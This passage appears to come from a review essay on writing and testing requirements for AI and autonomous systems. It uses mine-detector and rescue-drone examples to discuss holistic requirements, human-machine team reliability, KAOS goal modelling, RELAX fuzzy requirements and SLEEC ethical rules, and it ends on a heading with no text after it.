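Even a precise accuracy figure means little unless the parties agree on the mix of cases behind it. In another of Wiesbrock's examples, a supplier promises a system that will tell dogs from cats in 90% of photographs taken in Germany. The system correctly identifies 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures 94% and accepts the system, while one who uses 900 dogs and 100 cats measures 86% and rejects it. Germany has about three dogs for every four cats, and at that ratio the system's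 accuracy is 90.7%.

Wiesbrock, who works for a Berlin company called ITPower Solutions, proposes making the mix part of the requirement. He demonstrates the method for driverless trains:

1. The authors of the model list what can occur in the domain, such as types of track, signals, weather and people, and divide each property into classes. Wind, for example, can be strong, moderate, weak or calm. Each combination of classes is one kind of situation.
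2. They give each kind of situation a probability. Nobody could fill in a table of every combination, so they state how common each value is on its own and describe the links between values with simple functions. For example, temperature depends on the season. Software works out the combined probabilities.
3. Testers draw cases at random from the model, so common situations come up often and rare ones seldom.
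4. The parties agree on a failure rate and a level of confidence, which determine how many cases the testers must run before they can stop.

The customer and the builder can then discuss the model itself. A customer who sees that it contains almost no snow can object before anyone collects data. Testers can also reweight existing results to match the model, although they must recalculate the statistical confidence.

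The method assumes that the list includes everything that affects performance and that the probabilities are close to the real ones. Ideally, the system should also be equally likely to fail in any two situations of the same class, but Wiesbrock admits this is hardly possible to arrange systematically with realistic resources. He argues that an approximate model is still better than none, and cites his own earlier experiments, including one on a simple example. He also expects testers to rely on simulation because labelled images are expensive. The simulated scenes must therefore be realistic enough to cause the same failures as real ones.

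Random sampling also produces few examples of rare dangers. If children are on the track in one situation in a million, a test of 4,800 cases will almost certainly include none. The model allows testers to sample only situations involving children and set a separate limit for them, but someone must first decide that this limit is needed.

An enemy makes the probabilities unreliable. In a second example from De Cacqueray and colleagues, a drone has to recognise military targets, and 10% of its training images must contain decoys. In the field, the enemy chooses how many decoys to use, and will use more if they work. The method therefore suits a railway much better than a battlefield, because the weather doesn't depend on the train's weaknesses.

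### What research on current practice has found

Umm-e-Habiba and colleagues carried out a systematic mapping study of requirements engineering for AI, sorting the research by topic and method. Their search returned 1,790 results. After removing duplicates and irrelevant papers and following up citations, they had 126 studies, published between 2017 and July 2023. They identified 27 challenges in nine groups, the largest being specification, or writing down requirements. Thirty of the studies proposed new ways to specify requirements, while only three applied existing ones.

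Like Ahmad and colleagues' review, this study gives better evidence that a gap exists than that any remedy works. Of the 126 studies it covers, 74 proposed a solution, and only 20 both proposed and validated one. It also counts papers, so it measures what researchers write about, not how often a problem harms a real project.

For his thesis, Habibullah and his colleagues interviewed ten people who work with machine learning, then ran a survey and analysed 30 of the 42 full or partial responses. All ten interviewees said they measured, or needed to measure, qualities such as reliability, but they described explainability, fairness and robustness as hard to quantify. In the survey, 77% agreed that customers' lack of awareness of requirements for such qualities was a challenge, and 62% said the same of engineers. About three-quarters had faced at least one of the listed challenges in their own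 projects.

These results are good evidence that the problems exist but weak evidence of how common they are. Only 26 people answered the questions about awareness, the researchers recruited partly through their own contacts and social media, and the survey asked people whether they agreed with challenges that interviewees had already named.

The researchers also held seven group interviews with 19 people from five automotive companies. The participants found it hard to define complete and precise requirements at the start, and often relied on operational design domains and driving scenarios instead. They struggled to break down goals for the whole vehicle into data requirements, and to detect when a car had left its domain. They also had no common measure of how varied a dataset is, which makes it hard for a carmaker to tell a supplier what data to deliver.

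Fairness, one of the qualities that the interviewees found hard to quantify, can be partly quantified. Wiesbrock's separate limit for each skin colour expresses one aspect of it as a number that testers can, in principle, check. Explainability, another of these qualities, is harder to quantify. Umm-e-Habiba and colleagues found that the field has no consistent definition of it and that stakeholders understand it differently.

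## What is a holistic requirement?

Middleton's screening vehicle could meet every clause of its contract while the column it was supposed to protect drove into a minefield. One response is to require something of the whole arrangement, so that the buyer judges the vehicle, its users and their procedures together. Some writers call this a holistic requirement, but the term seems to have no settled definition. Specialists in autonomous systems more often apply the word to testing, as Scheidt did in *A Holistic Look at Testing Autonomous Systems* (2016). When they ask for something broader than a technical requirement, they may mean any of four things:

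- **A requirement on the human-machine team.** Helmer, Boardman and colleagues (2024), in *Human-centred Test and Evaluation of Military AI*, call for a "wholistic" approach to testing that treats the human as part of the system. For the mine detector, the requirement might be that drivers who receive a warning stop short of the mine.
- **A requirement on the mission outcome.** Hepworth, an Australian Army officer and one of Helmer's co-authors, wants assurance to focus on outcomes because rules about inputs may not suit unpredictable systems. The column must cross the minefield intact, however it manages to do so.
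- **A requirement on the whole life of the system.** Assaad and Hepworth (2025), in *A systems engineering lifecycle approach to responsible AI*, argue for viewing a system holistically from planning through to maintenance. The detector must still work after its tenth software update, with crews who never met the people who designed it.
- **A requirement on human needs and values.** Ahmad, Abdelrazek and colleagues (2023), in *Requirements Practices and Gaps When Engineering Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence Systems*, give the example of a face recognition system that is fast, as its builders intended, but discriminates by skin colour. The mine detector shouldn't protect soldiers by sending heavy traffic through villages.

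These uses overlap, partly because the same few people wrote several of the sources. Boardman, for instance, also wrote *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle* with McNeish, a colleague at Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. They argue that human control depends on regulation, training and operating procedures as well as on the machine's design.

Even people at the same meeting can disagree about what a broad term covers. Helmer and colleagues' paper reports on a conference session in Seoul, where the organisers asked the audience what "human-centred" testing of military AI includes. More than half agreed that it includes testing systems with human operators in the intended setting. The audience split evenly on whether it includes asking stakeholders about their values to determine requirements, and more people disagreed than agreed that it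 includes measuring human performance. The audience also said it did not want to spend time on definitions. A buyer who asks for "holistic requirements" should therefore specify what they should cover.

### How it differs from similar statements

A non-functional requirement concerns a quality, such as endurance, and can apply to a single battery. "Holistic" describes how much of the arrangement a requirement covers, so a requirement can be both non-functional and holistic. The overlap is largest for qualities that depend on other people. For example, engineers can't tell whether a delivery robot is considerate by testing it on an empty pavement. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) includes one such quality, respect for social and cultural norms, alongside safety and security as something engineers should consider.

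A capability requirement is often broad, because users write it before anyone has chosen a design, but it isn't always holistic. Middleton's example of detecting 95% of expected threats covers only what the machine detects, so the machine can meet it even if nobody acts on the detections.

An ethical principle is too general for a buyer to use in deciding which systems to reject. Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems*, derive a more specific rule for a network of body sensors that monitors a patient's health. They start from the principle of autonomy, use the patient's consent as a proxy for it, and arrive at the rule that the system may monitor only the vital signs the patient has authorised. A tester can check this rule, but a system could satisfy it even if the patient agreed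 without understanding the question. A holistic requirement might be that nine in ten patients can explain, a week after agreeing, what the system records and how to stop it.

Holistic requirements are most easily confused with vague ones, because early drafts of both tend to contain words such as "sufficient". Boardman and McNeish reproduce draft requirements from a NATO research group on human control. Under one, a system shall provide "[sufficient time]" for trained people to understand the situation, predict what the system will do, decide whether to intervene, and act. The square brackets mark a criterion that each project must fill in and pair with an acceptance test, often a trial with users. For example, a project might require 18 of 20 trained operators to stop a vehicle within 15 seconds of the first sign of trouble.

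Boardman and McNeish themselves define a requirement as unambiguous and either testable or measurable, so the draft doesn't qualify until somebody fills in the brackets. An informal requirement isn't necessarily holistic. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) gives "always yield to traffic on the left" as an example of an informal system-level requirement. This requirement leaves out distances and speeds, but it concerns only what one vehicle does.

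### Two requirements for one mine detector

Suppose that a buyer writes a technical requirement and a holistic one for the same detector:

- **Technical:** "At 15 km/h on dry soil, the detector shall find at least 95% of each listed type of mine buried up to 20 cm deep, with no more than one false alarm per kilometre."
- **Holistic:** "In at least 18 of 20 trials, a column of ten vehicles, with drivers from an ordinary unit after two days' training, shall cross a 20 km route containing dummy mines within two hours, without driving over a mine."

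Testers would discover different failures by checking them:

| Failure | Technical requirement | Holistic requirement |
|---|---|---|
| The detector often misses one listed type of mine | Found | Possibly missed, if the drivers spot those mines themselves |
| Drivers stop braking for warnings after a dozen false alarms | Missed, because the false alarms are within the limit | Found, if they then drive over a mine |
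| Drivers stop for so long at each warning that the crossing takes five hours | Missed | Found |
| A software update two years later makes the detector worse | Missed, unless someone repeats the test | Missed, unless someone repeats the trials |
| The column avoids the mines by driving through a village | Missed | Missed |

The holistic requirement here covers the team and the mission. The buyer would need further requirements to cover the system's later life and the villagers' needs.

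Passing the holistic requirement is also weaker evidence than it looks. A column whose true chance of crossing safely and on time is only 80% still has about a one in five chance of passing at least 18 of 20 independent trials. Testers could run the detector alone over thousands of buried mines, but they can't easily find thousands of fresh drivers. Helmer and colleagues say that most systems will have tens of human test participants at best, and that nobody has yet demonstrated a way around the problem. Simulated users would help, but they say nobody can currently model users in a validated way.

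### The argument for requiring something of the whole

The case for holistic requirements can be put in four steps:

1. What a system achieves in use depends on how its parts, including the people, interact.
2. Testing the parts separately does not reveal the results of that interaction.
3. Builders and testers give most of their attention to what the requirements cover.
4. A buyer who cares about the result should therefore require something of the whole.

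Assaad and Hepworth argue for step 1 by pointing to emergent properties, which belong to a system as a whole because they arise from interactions between its components. Their example is an aircraft, which cannot operate without pilots, maintainers, regulators and manufacturers.

A fictional case in the European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025) shows such interactions in more detail. An operator flies an armed drone that can complete its attack by itself if it loses the radio link. Its software can't distinguish friendly vehicles from enemy ones, so while the drone is above her own troops, their safety depends on her keeping the autonomous mode off. She later selects an enemy personnel carrier and confirms the target, but loses the video when the drone is still several hundred metres away, too late to abort the attack. Only a teammate watching video from another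 aircraft can tell her that the drone has disabled the carrier. A test of the tracking software could show how often the drone hits a moving vehicle in dust, but not whether a tired operator would leave the wrong mode on or what she would do if her teammate had no video.

Step 2 is about what testers can predict from the parts. Helmer and colleagues give the example of two AI systems, one 95% reliable and the other 90%. The first may do worse in practice if its users struggle to make up for its errors. A simple model shows how. Let *a* be the share of cases that the machine gets right, *c* the share of its errors that the operator corrects, and *w* the share of its correct answers that the operator wrongly overrides. The team's reliability is then:

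*R* = *a*(1 − *w*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

Suppose operators of the 95% machine correct 20% of its errors and wrongly override 4% of its correct answers. The team is then right 92.2% of the time. If operators of the 90% machine correct 70% of its errors and override 1% of its correct answers, the team is right 96.1% of the time. These figures are invented, but they show that the less accurate machine can produce the more accurate team even when operators behave normally. Helmer complains that developers often assume a human will fix the machine's errors without testing that assumption, and often overlook the chance that the human will reject a correct answer.

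Separate tests can be adequate even when parts interact. The strength of a bridge depends on how its parts work together, but engineers can calculate much of it from the properties of steel because they have a reliable theory of how the parts combine. They have no equally good theory of people, and Helmer says that there are fundamental gaps in predicting human behaviour even with simple systems. IDA, the institute for which Porter and colleagues wrote their study of autonomy, concludes in a briefing on human-machine teams that testers must measure the team itself, because measuring the human and the machine separately is not enough. Assaad and Hepworth extend the point to machines that work together. A platform may work by itself but fail when engineers connect it to others, and such problems increase with the number of systems.

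This argument rests on expert judgement. Assaad and Hepworth illustrate their approach with an imagined command-and-control system, and neither they nor Helmer and colleagues measure how often separate tests mislead buyers. The argument is still convincing where people must correct or obey a machine, because the buyer would otherwise have to guess *c* and *w*. It is weaker for a machine that works alone on a task its engineers understand well.

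A holistic requirement is most useful for interactions that engineers don't yet understand. Once they understand an interaction, they can often write a technical requirement for it. For example, if drivers need four seconds to react, the contract can require a warning at least four seconds before the vehicle reaches a mine.

Even if the argument is sound, a contractor may be unable to guarantee the result. Middleton wants exact performance specifications so that the buyer can hold the contractor accountable, but the contractor doesn't choose the drivers or decide how long they sleep. If a badly trained driver ignores a warning, the contractor can reasonably refuse the blame.

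The buyer can reduce this problem by specifying the human side as well. Boardman and McNeish's drafts refer throughout to "appropriately trained" humans, and a contract could state what training the drivers receive, who provides it and how the testers select the drivers. Alternatively, the buyer can hold the contractor only to the technical requirements and make the holistic one a condition for putting the system into service. The buyer then bears the cost if the system meets the technical requirements but fails the holistic one, which seems fair when the buyer controls the crews and procedures.

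Test pilots' rating scales are a partial precedent from aviation. According to Defense Acquisition Magazine (2025), the scales assess the pilot and aircraft together, so the pilot's skill, alertness and judgement affect the score. Nobody has yet developed a scale for aircraft with AI systems. The existing scales also rank results without measuring how far apart they are. On the scale for pilot-induced oscillation, in which a pilot's corrections make the aircraft swing further, twice the score doesn't mean the aircraft is twice as susceptible.

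Two assessors may disagree about ratings of this kind, but a holistic requirement doesn't have to depend on ratings. IDA wants measures of the team to be quantitative, objective and relevant to the mission. For example, testers can score the minefield crossing by counting.

A holistic score measures the machine and its operators together, so good operators can hide a machine's weaknesses. Suppose two teams have operators who never override a correct answer. In the first, the machine is right 80% of the time and the operators correct 80% of its errors, so the team is right 96% of the time. In the second, the machine is right 95% of the time and the operators correct only 20% of its errors, which also gives 96%. But if fatigue halves the share of errors that operators correct, the first team drops to 88% and the second only to 95.5%.

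The weakness can also shift blame to the user. Boardman and McNeish warn of "nominal" human control, where a person is present mainly to satisfy a policy but has too little time or understanding to affect what happens. They cite the "moral crumple zone", in which the human takes the blame for a failure, much as part of a car absorbs the force of a crash. A buyer who looks only at the team's score might accept such an arrangement, because the score doesn't show how much the operator had to do to achieve it.

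### Above technical requirements or instead of them?

These objections are strong reasons not to use holistic requirements alone. A minimum standard for the machine would have exposed the one that was right only 80% of the time, however many of its errors the operators corrected. Technical requirements also help engineers find the cause of a failure. If the column drives over a mine, they need to know whether the detector missed it, the warning came late, or the driver ignored it.

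The holistic requirement therefore belongs above the technical ones, as the purpose they are meant to serve. Assaad and Hepworth describe a similar arrangement. Planners look at the overall system first, designers then work out detailed requirements for each platform, and testers later check both levels. Leahy and colleagues say that engineers must refine requirements about a system's behaviour across its possible environments into functional requirements before verifying them, because real-world trials of the behaviour itself would take too long.

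If a system meets every technical requirement but fails the holistic one, the technical requirements probably left something out, and the buyer should revise them. If it meets the holistic requirement but fails a technical one, testers should find out why before anyone waives the failure. The threshold may have been stricter than the mission needed, or skilled operators may have compensated for a fault.

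The buyer also needs to know early whether it can afford to test the whole system. DoD wants testers to check that a requirement is testable in principle and that they can build a workable test programme around it. Helmer and colleagues add that testers traditionally bring in users late in development, when the design is hard to change. Testing a rough prototype with even five drivers could show that they stop trusting the warnings after a dozen false alarms, while the builder can still fix the problem.

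### Human needs in practice

A separate research literature covers requirements about human needs and values, but there is little evidence on how practitioners handle them. Ahmad and colleagues based the survey in *Requirements Practices and Gaps* on guidelines from Google, Microsoft and Apple, a planning template for machine learning, and earlier research. They sorted the combined material into six areas: user needs, the model, data, feedback and user control, explainability and trust, and errors and failure. They then asked people who build AI systems which items belong in requirements work.

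Sixty-five people agreed to take part and 29 completed the survey. Sixteen were researchers, most of whom also had another role, and only three reported roles in requirements engineering. Twenty-one participants wrote functional requirements for AI components and 15 wrote data requirements, but only seven wrote non-functional requirements for AI and six wrote ethical ones. These figures suggest that requirements about values are less common than those about functions, although the sample is too small and self-selected to estimate the difference. None of the participants had worked on automated vehicles.

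The paper concludes that requirements engineers should address all the listed items, because at least one participant selected each of them. This is a very low standard, since a single selection among 29 participants was enough to include an item. The question also asked which items "should be or are" addressed, so an answer could describe either an opinion or a practice. The differences between items are more informative. Nineteen participants chose explaining to users how the system uses their information, but only ten chose explaining what the AI cannot do. Leaving out that second explanation could be dangerous in an autonomous system, because users who don't know its limits can't tell when to intervene.

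Ahmad, Abdelrazek and colleagues (2023) turned the six areas into a method in *Requirements Engineering Framework for Human-centered Artificial Intelligence Software Systems*. The method consists of a map of the areas, a catalogue of questions for the project team, and a set of symbols for diagramming the answers. The top-level diagram gives an overview of all six areas, which they call a "holistic view" of the requirements.

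They tried the method on software that sharpens 360-degree videos for virtual reality headsets, working with the machine learning expert who had built the AI component over four sessions totaling about eleven and a half hours. One resulting technical requirement was that the software should improve the video's resolution by a factor of four. The team also planned to have viewers score the picture quality from 1 to 100, and to change the model's training if the scores were unacceptable. These scores could reveal when a video met the resolution target but still looked wrong to viewers.

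During the session on data, the participants found that the original videos were unsuitable for training and needed cleaning, and that they could not specify some requirements until they had tried the data on the model. These observations are useful, but they come from one project that was nearly complete, and the expert who judged the method became a co-author of the paper. The expert compared the results with the project's original way of setting requirements, which can't show whether the catalogue works better than an ordinary checklist. For lack of time, the evaluation covered only user needs, the model and data. It left out feedback and user control, explainability and trust, and errors and failure, which matter most when a person has to supervise a machine.

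## How is a broad goal turned into requirements that can be checked?

A buyer who puts a holistic requirement above the technical ones still has to work out what the technical ones should be. Engineers have several methods for this, and one example can illustrate them all. An imaginary mountain rescue service wants to buy a drone that searches for missing people. Its first draft requires the drone to "support the rescue team well".

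Nobody could use that wording to reject a drone. A builder whose drone searches slowly and almost never raises a false alarm could claim that it supports the team well, and so could a builder whose drone searches fast but raises twenty false alarms an hour.

### Splitting the goal

In goal modelling, engineers draw a diagram of a goal, the smaller goals that would achieve it, and who is responsible for each. KAOS, one of the established methods, treats a goal as something that several "agents" achieve together. An agent can be a person, a device or a program. For the drone, the work might go as follows:

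1. **Ask why.** The team wants support so that it can reach the missing person alive. This higher goal shows that the drone's photographs matter only if somebody acts on them. It also allows other answers, such as more search dogs.
2. **Ask how.** The engineers split the goal into parts that must all succeed: photograph the search area, recognise a person, confirm the sighting, and give the team the location. KAOS calls this an AND-refinement. An OR-refinement records alternatives. For example, software could pick out people in the photographs, or an operator could watch live video.
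3. **Stop when one agent can take responsibility.** A goal that needs no more splitting is a leaf. If software is responsible for it, the leaf becomes a software requirement. If a person is responsible, it is an assumption, and the rescue service has to make it true through training and staffing.
4. **Mark the soft goals.** These have no clear-cut test. "Keep the operator's workload low" and "disturb other walkers as little as possible" are soft goals.
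5. **Record what each design choice helps or hurts.** A choice often helps one goal at the expense of another.
6. **Attach an acceptance criterion to every leaf.**

The record from step 5 might look like this:

| Design choice | Search quickly | Recognise a person | Low workload | Little disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fly at 120 m instead of 60 m | Helps | Hurts | Hurts, through more false alerts | Helps |
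| Let software pick out people for the operator to check | No effect | Depends on the software | Helps | No effect |
| Carry a loudspeaker | Hurts, because the weight shortens flights | Helps, if the person can wave back | Hurts | Hurts |

Step 6 gives each leaf a check:

| Leaf | Responsible | Acceptance criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph the search area | Drone | At least 95% of a 2 km² area within an hour |
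| Recognise a person | Recognition software | At least 90% of test dummies, with no more than three false alerts an hour |
| Confirm the sighting | Operator | At least 95% of true alerts confirmed within 30 seconds |
| Give the location | Drone | Within 15 metres in at least 95% of cases |

The soft goals also need criteria, although these will be proxies. For workload, the service might ask operators to rate their effort after a three-hour exercise. The drone's messages to the rescuers need their own requirements.

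Writing a criterion can settle a design question without anyone noticing. Suppose the camera sees a strip 50 metres wide from a height of 60 metres, and the drone flies at 8 metres per second. It then photographs 1.44 km² an hour, which is too slow to meet the first criterion. At 120 metres the strip is twice as wide, so the drone can photograph 95% of the area in about 40 minutes, but a person takes up only a quarter as many pixels. Whoever wrote "within an hour" has ruled out the lower height and made recognition harder. If they looked at the table of design choices, they might decide to allow two hours or buy two drones instead.

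### Goal modelling in a police project

*Data-Dependent Goal Modeling for ML-Enabled Law Enforcement Systems* (Alrajeh, Nowack and colleagues, 2026) is one of the first detailed accounts of using KAOS on a real project with machine learning. Since late 2020, the team has worked with a British law enforcement agency on software that helps investigators identify suspects in online child sexual abuse cases.

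Two researchers independently wrote down the goals they found in notes from interviews with 11 investigators. They agreed on 429 goals and had to discuss another 474. More than half of the goals therefore depended at first on who read the notes, although agreement improved in later interviews.

After removing duplicates, the team had 557 goals, 499 of them functional. It classed 203 of the functional goals as assumptions about people and other things outside the software. Only 30 of the remaining 296 were within the prototype's scope. The team assigned 15 of the 30 to machine learning, 13 to ordinary software and two to investigators.

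The team often got stuck splitting goals that used phrases such as "high harm", which investigators understood differently and which matched nothing definite in the data. The team labelled 339 cases, made up of chat logs, forum posts and messages, using a list that grew to 636 kinds of behaviour. It could link only 106 of these labels to anything in the goal model. Some goals had no matching label, so the team had to add labels, ask for more data, or drop the goal.

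Alrajeh and colleagues conclude that engineers must look at the data while they split the goals, not afterwards as KAOS traditionally assumes. The same would hold for the drone. If the rescue service has no photographs of people half covered by snow, its engineers can't rely on a learned component to recognise them. They must collect such photographs, leave the job to the operator, or state that the drone doesn't do it.

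For the leaves assigned to machine learning, the acceptance criteria were thresholds for precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged passages that really contain the feature in question, and recall is the share of passages containing the feature that the software flags. The paper gives a precision of at least 0.75 and a recall of at least 0.85 as an example. It also reports results for three features, each with two kinds of model. Taking the better model for each feature gives:

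| Labelled examples | Precision | Recall | Meets the example thresholds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 957 | 0.92 | 0.94 | Yes |
| 664 | 0.80 | 0.78 | No |
| 72 | 0.83 | 1.00 | Yes |

When a model performed too poorly, the team relabelled the data, changed the goal, or gave the job to another agent. The perfect recall in the last row is weak evidence because there were only 72 examples. Even if the model had found all 72 in a test, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 4% by the rule of three.

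The team recorded the preference for recall over precision as a soft goal, since overlooking a suspect is worse than reading an irrelevant passage. It handled fairness, another soft goal, by making investigators responsible for checking predictions and flagging biased ones. This responsibility is hard to fulfill because an investigator who works from the software's suggestions can't easily see whom it has left out.

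The paper shows that a team can derive thresholds for a model from investigators' goals. It measures how well the models label text, but not whether investigators identify more suspects, which was the system's purpose.

### Stating how far a requirement may bend

Some of the resulting requirements can't be met in all conditions. A missing person may be walking, so the rescue service might require the drone to photograph each part of the search area every 20 minutes. The drone won't manage this in a strong headwind. An engineer could add an exception for wind, then others for rain and a weak battery, but the list would never be complete.

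*RELAX* (Whittle, Sawyer and colleagues, 2009) proposes a language for stating explicitly how a requirement may be loosened. The engineer takes each "shall" statement and asks in which conditions the system might fail to meet it. If the system must meet it even then, the engineer leaves the statement unchanged, and RELAX calls it an invariant. Otherwise the engineer loosens it with a phrase such as "as early as possible", "as many as possible" or "as close as possible to". The engineer then adds four notes to the loosened requirement, recording what matters in the environment (ENV), what the system can monitor (MON), how the monitored information reveals the state of the environment (REL), and which other requirements are affected (DEP).

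The drone's requirement might become:

- **Requirement:** The drone SHALL photograph each part of the search area AS CLOSE AS POSSIBLE TO every 20 minutes.
- **ENV:** the time since the drone last photographed each part.
- **MON:** the satellite positioning receiver and the camera's log.
- **REL:** the position and the log together give the time since the last photograph.
- **DEP:** the drone SHALL keep enough charge to return to its launch point (invariant).

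RELAX uses fuzzy logic to define "as close as possible to" mathematically. An interval can belong to the set "about 20 minutes" to a degree between 0 and 1, called its membership value, whereas in ordinary logic it either is 20 minutes or isn't. In Whittle and colleagues' example of "roughly 2", the number 2 has a membership value of 1, anything below 1.5 or above 2.5 has a value of 0, and the value changes linearly between these points.

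If the rescue service accepts anything between 10 and 30 minutes as at least slightly close to 20, the membership of an interval of *t* minutes is:

*m*(*t*) = max(0, 1 − |*t* − 20| / 10)

An interval of 24 minutes then has a membership of 1 − 4/10 = 0.6. Returning early also lowers the membership, which makes sense if early returns take flying time from other parts of the area. If they do no harm, the service should choose a function that stays at 1 below 20 minutes.

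The 0.6 describes how well 24 minutes fits the request and is not a probability. A drone that returned after exactly 24 minutes on every pass would score 0.6, even though its return time would be certain.

For acceptance, the parties still need a cut-off. If they require a membership of at least 0.5, the drone passes with any interval from 15 to 25 minutes, so they could have specified that range directly. The fuzzy version is more useful during flight. Under a plain range, 21 and 25 minutes are equally good, but with membership values the drone's software can rank 21 above 25 and weigh the delay against other relaxed requirements.

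Each relaxed requirement needs a minimum, because "as possible" alone gives the buyer little protection. A builder whose drone returns only every two hours can say that nothing better was possible with that battery. The buyer also needs to decide which requirements are invariants, meaning they can't be relaxed.

Cheng, Sawyer and colleagues (2009), in *A goal-based modeling approach to develop requirements of an adaptive system*, combine RELAX with goal modelling. They use a form of threat modelling to find sources of uncertainty, and relax requirements in the goal model to handle them. For the drone, wind threatens both the 20-minute interval and the reserve of charge. The goal model would show that the service can temporarily relax the interval, but not the reserve.

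### Rules with exceptions

Legal and ethical norms often have exceptions that a sliding scale can't express. For instance, a carer should ask before calling for help unless the person is unconscious. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) describes how to write such norms as SLEEC rules. These rules complement a goal model because, as *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) explains, they govern how a system responds to particular conditions rather than its overall objectives.

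A SLEEC rule has a trigger, a response, often a deadline, and any number of "unless" clauses. It can also have an "otherwise" clause, which *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (2024) describes as a fallback. To write a rule, a group that might include ethicists, lawyers, engineers and users starts from a principle, chooses a proxy for it, and matches the proxy to something the machine can sense or do.

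For the drone, the principle might be privacy, the proxy a person waving the drone away, and the matching ability gesture recognition. The rule could then be:

"When the drone finds a person, it shall approach to 20 metres within one minute to take a clearer photograph, unless the person waves it away, in which case it shall withdraw to 100 metres."

But people also wave for help. If the drone can't tell the two gestures apart, the group needs another proxy, such as a spoken answer to a question from the loudspeaker. Calinescu and colleagues expect groups to revise the machine's abilities in this way. They say the project should stop if no workable combination of abilities and rules exists.

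The word "unless" is also ambiguous. Logicians sometimes read "A unless B" as "A or B or both". On that reading, "the drone withdraws unless the person is injured" permits the drone to abandon an injured person, because withdrawing makes the first half true. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) recommends "if, then, else" instead, as in "if the person is injured, then the drone stays, else it withdraws".

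**A conflict between two rules.** Because the rules have an exact form, software can check whether they contradict each other. Calinescu and colleagues give an example from a robot that helps a person with mild impairments at home. In plain English, two of its rules are:

- When the smoke alarm sounds, the robot calls emergency support within two minutes.
- When the robot finds the person on the floor, it calls emergency support within four minutes, unless the person doesn't assent, in which case it must not call for three minutes.

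Suppose the person falls and turns down help, and the smoke alarm sounds 30 seconds later. The smoke rule requires a call within two and a half minutes of the fall, but the other rule forbids one until three minutes have passed, so the robot can't obey both. (Their table of rules gives four minutes for this ban, but their explanation of the conflict uses three.)

Calinescu and colleagues suggest cutting the ban to one minute. The robot can then wait for the ban to end and still have a minute to call, even if the alarm sounds immediately after the fall.

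This removes the contradiction, but it may not be the best answer. The robot may still wait up to a minute while the alarm sounds. A person who turns down help when there is no fire also loses two minutes of protection from an unwanted call. An exception for smoke would avoid both problems by lifting the ban only when the alarm sounds. The software can confirm that either version is consistent, but people have to choose between them.

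*LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025) presents a tool that also checks for redundant rules, rules that prevent the system from doing something it should do, and "insufficient" sets of rules, which a system can fully obey while still doing something undesirable. Calinescu and colleagues report that this kind of check showed the robot's rule about falls to be too restrictive for its purpose. This may be because an unconscious person, like one who refuses, doesn't assent.

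The tool can check for insufficiency only after people specify which behaviours are undesirable. For example, some lost children hide from searchers. Unless someone specifies that the drone must not frighten a child into hiding, the tool won't check for rules that allow this.

**Who settles a conflict.** Silva Junior and colleagues, whose work on body sensors produced the rule about monitoring only authorised vital signs, put values into the goal model as goals in their own right and wrote software that translates the model into SLEEC rules. The checker then found a conflict. If a patient limited their consent while the system was tracking their vital signs outdoors, one rule required the tracking to stop and another required it to continue. People had to negotiate to settle the conflict.

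Two requirements experts and the system's engineer met to resolve this. The engineer objected that turning off the sensors would undermine the system's main function. They agreed to anonymize the data and change how the system transmits it, and they removed the restriction on outdoor tracking.

The checker was useful here because it exposed the conflict at the design stage. The paper says that such conflicts should involve non-technical stakeholders, but no patient took part in this session. The agreed solution lets the sensors keep recording after a patient has limited permission. Some patients might accept that if the data are anonymous and others might not, but the participants had no way to find out during the session. Silva Junior and colleagues call their evaluation preliminary.

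### Turning ethics into contract terms

CNA, a research centre that works for the US Navy, made an ambitious attempt to turn broad principles into requirements that can be checked. For *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making*, Stumborg, Roh and Rosen (2021) reviewed almost 200 documents about autonomous systems, including some by campaigners against autonomous weapons. They recorded 4,641 concerns and reduced them to 565 "risk elements" in 13 dimensions, such as command and control, human-machine teaming, and civil and natural rights.

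The study summarised by CNA (2021) words each risk element as a question so that a buyer can easily turn it into a requirement. For example, the question of whether the system can recognise the symbols that mark protected people and objects, such as the Red Cross and Red Crescent, becomes a requirement that the system "shall recognize" those symbols. CNA claims that this approach can turn AI ethics into "measurable and testable contractual obligations".

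The claim is fair for many of the questions. One is whether there is a written policy on how long to keep training data, and any two inspectors would give the same answer. The list also saves each buyer from writing one from scratch. The rescue service could borrow the question of whether the system can report malfunctions to its operator, even though the study is about military systems. Once such an item is in a contract, the buyer can generally refuse to pay if the contractor doesn't meet it.

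The conversion also loses a good deal:

- **Concerns that nobody could test.** Stumborg and colleagues deleted concerns that were not "measurable, testable, or otherwise actionable". The remaining items are therefore testable partly because of how they chose them. "Support the rescue team well" might not have survived.
- **Thresholds and conditions.** Most of the items are yes-or-no questions. A system that recognises a clean Red Cross flag at 50 metres can recognise the symbol, but the "shall" statement doesn't specify how often it must do so, from how far away, or through smoke. A buyer still has to add all of that.
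- **The original meaning.** One of DoD's ethical principles is that AI should be "traceable", which includes relevant staff having an appropriate understanding of the technology. Stumborg and colleagues suggest defining a system as traceable if it satisfies 53 questions about records kept before it enters service. A contractor could produce every record without anybody having read them.

Some vague words remain. Stumborg and colleagues acknowledge that one of the 53 questions depends on what counts as "suspect" documentation, and that they can't measure the "appropriate" in "appropriate levels of human judgment" or the "meaningful" in "meaningful human control". Another question is whether the system can distinguish benign from hostile intentions. They expect that to need extensive basic research, so putting it in a contract today would create an obligation that no contractor could meet.

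Stumborg and colleagues describe the items on the list as considerations rather than obligations. A programme manager discards those that don't apply and divides the rest into ones the system must meet and ones that would be nice to have. Military commanders inherit any risk the manager leaves unaddressed.

Stumborg and colleagues' recommendation is narrower than CNA's claim. They want contracts to require the "presence of ethical use enablers", meaning features that help people use a system ethically, rather than "ethical use" itself, because a contract for a machine can't impose duties on its operators. The approach works on this narrower reading. For example, a contract can require a drone to recognise a Red Cross, even though it can't ensure that the commander chooses well when the drone reports one.

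### Every leaf passes and the goal fails

Even if the rescue drone meets all four criteria for the leaves, the team may still fail to find the missing person, for several reasons.

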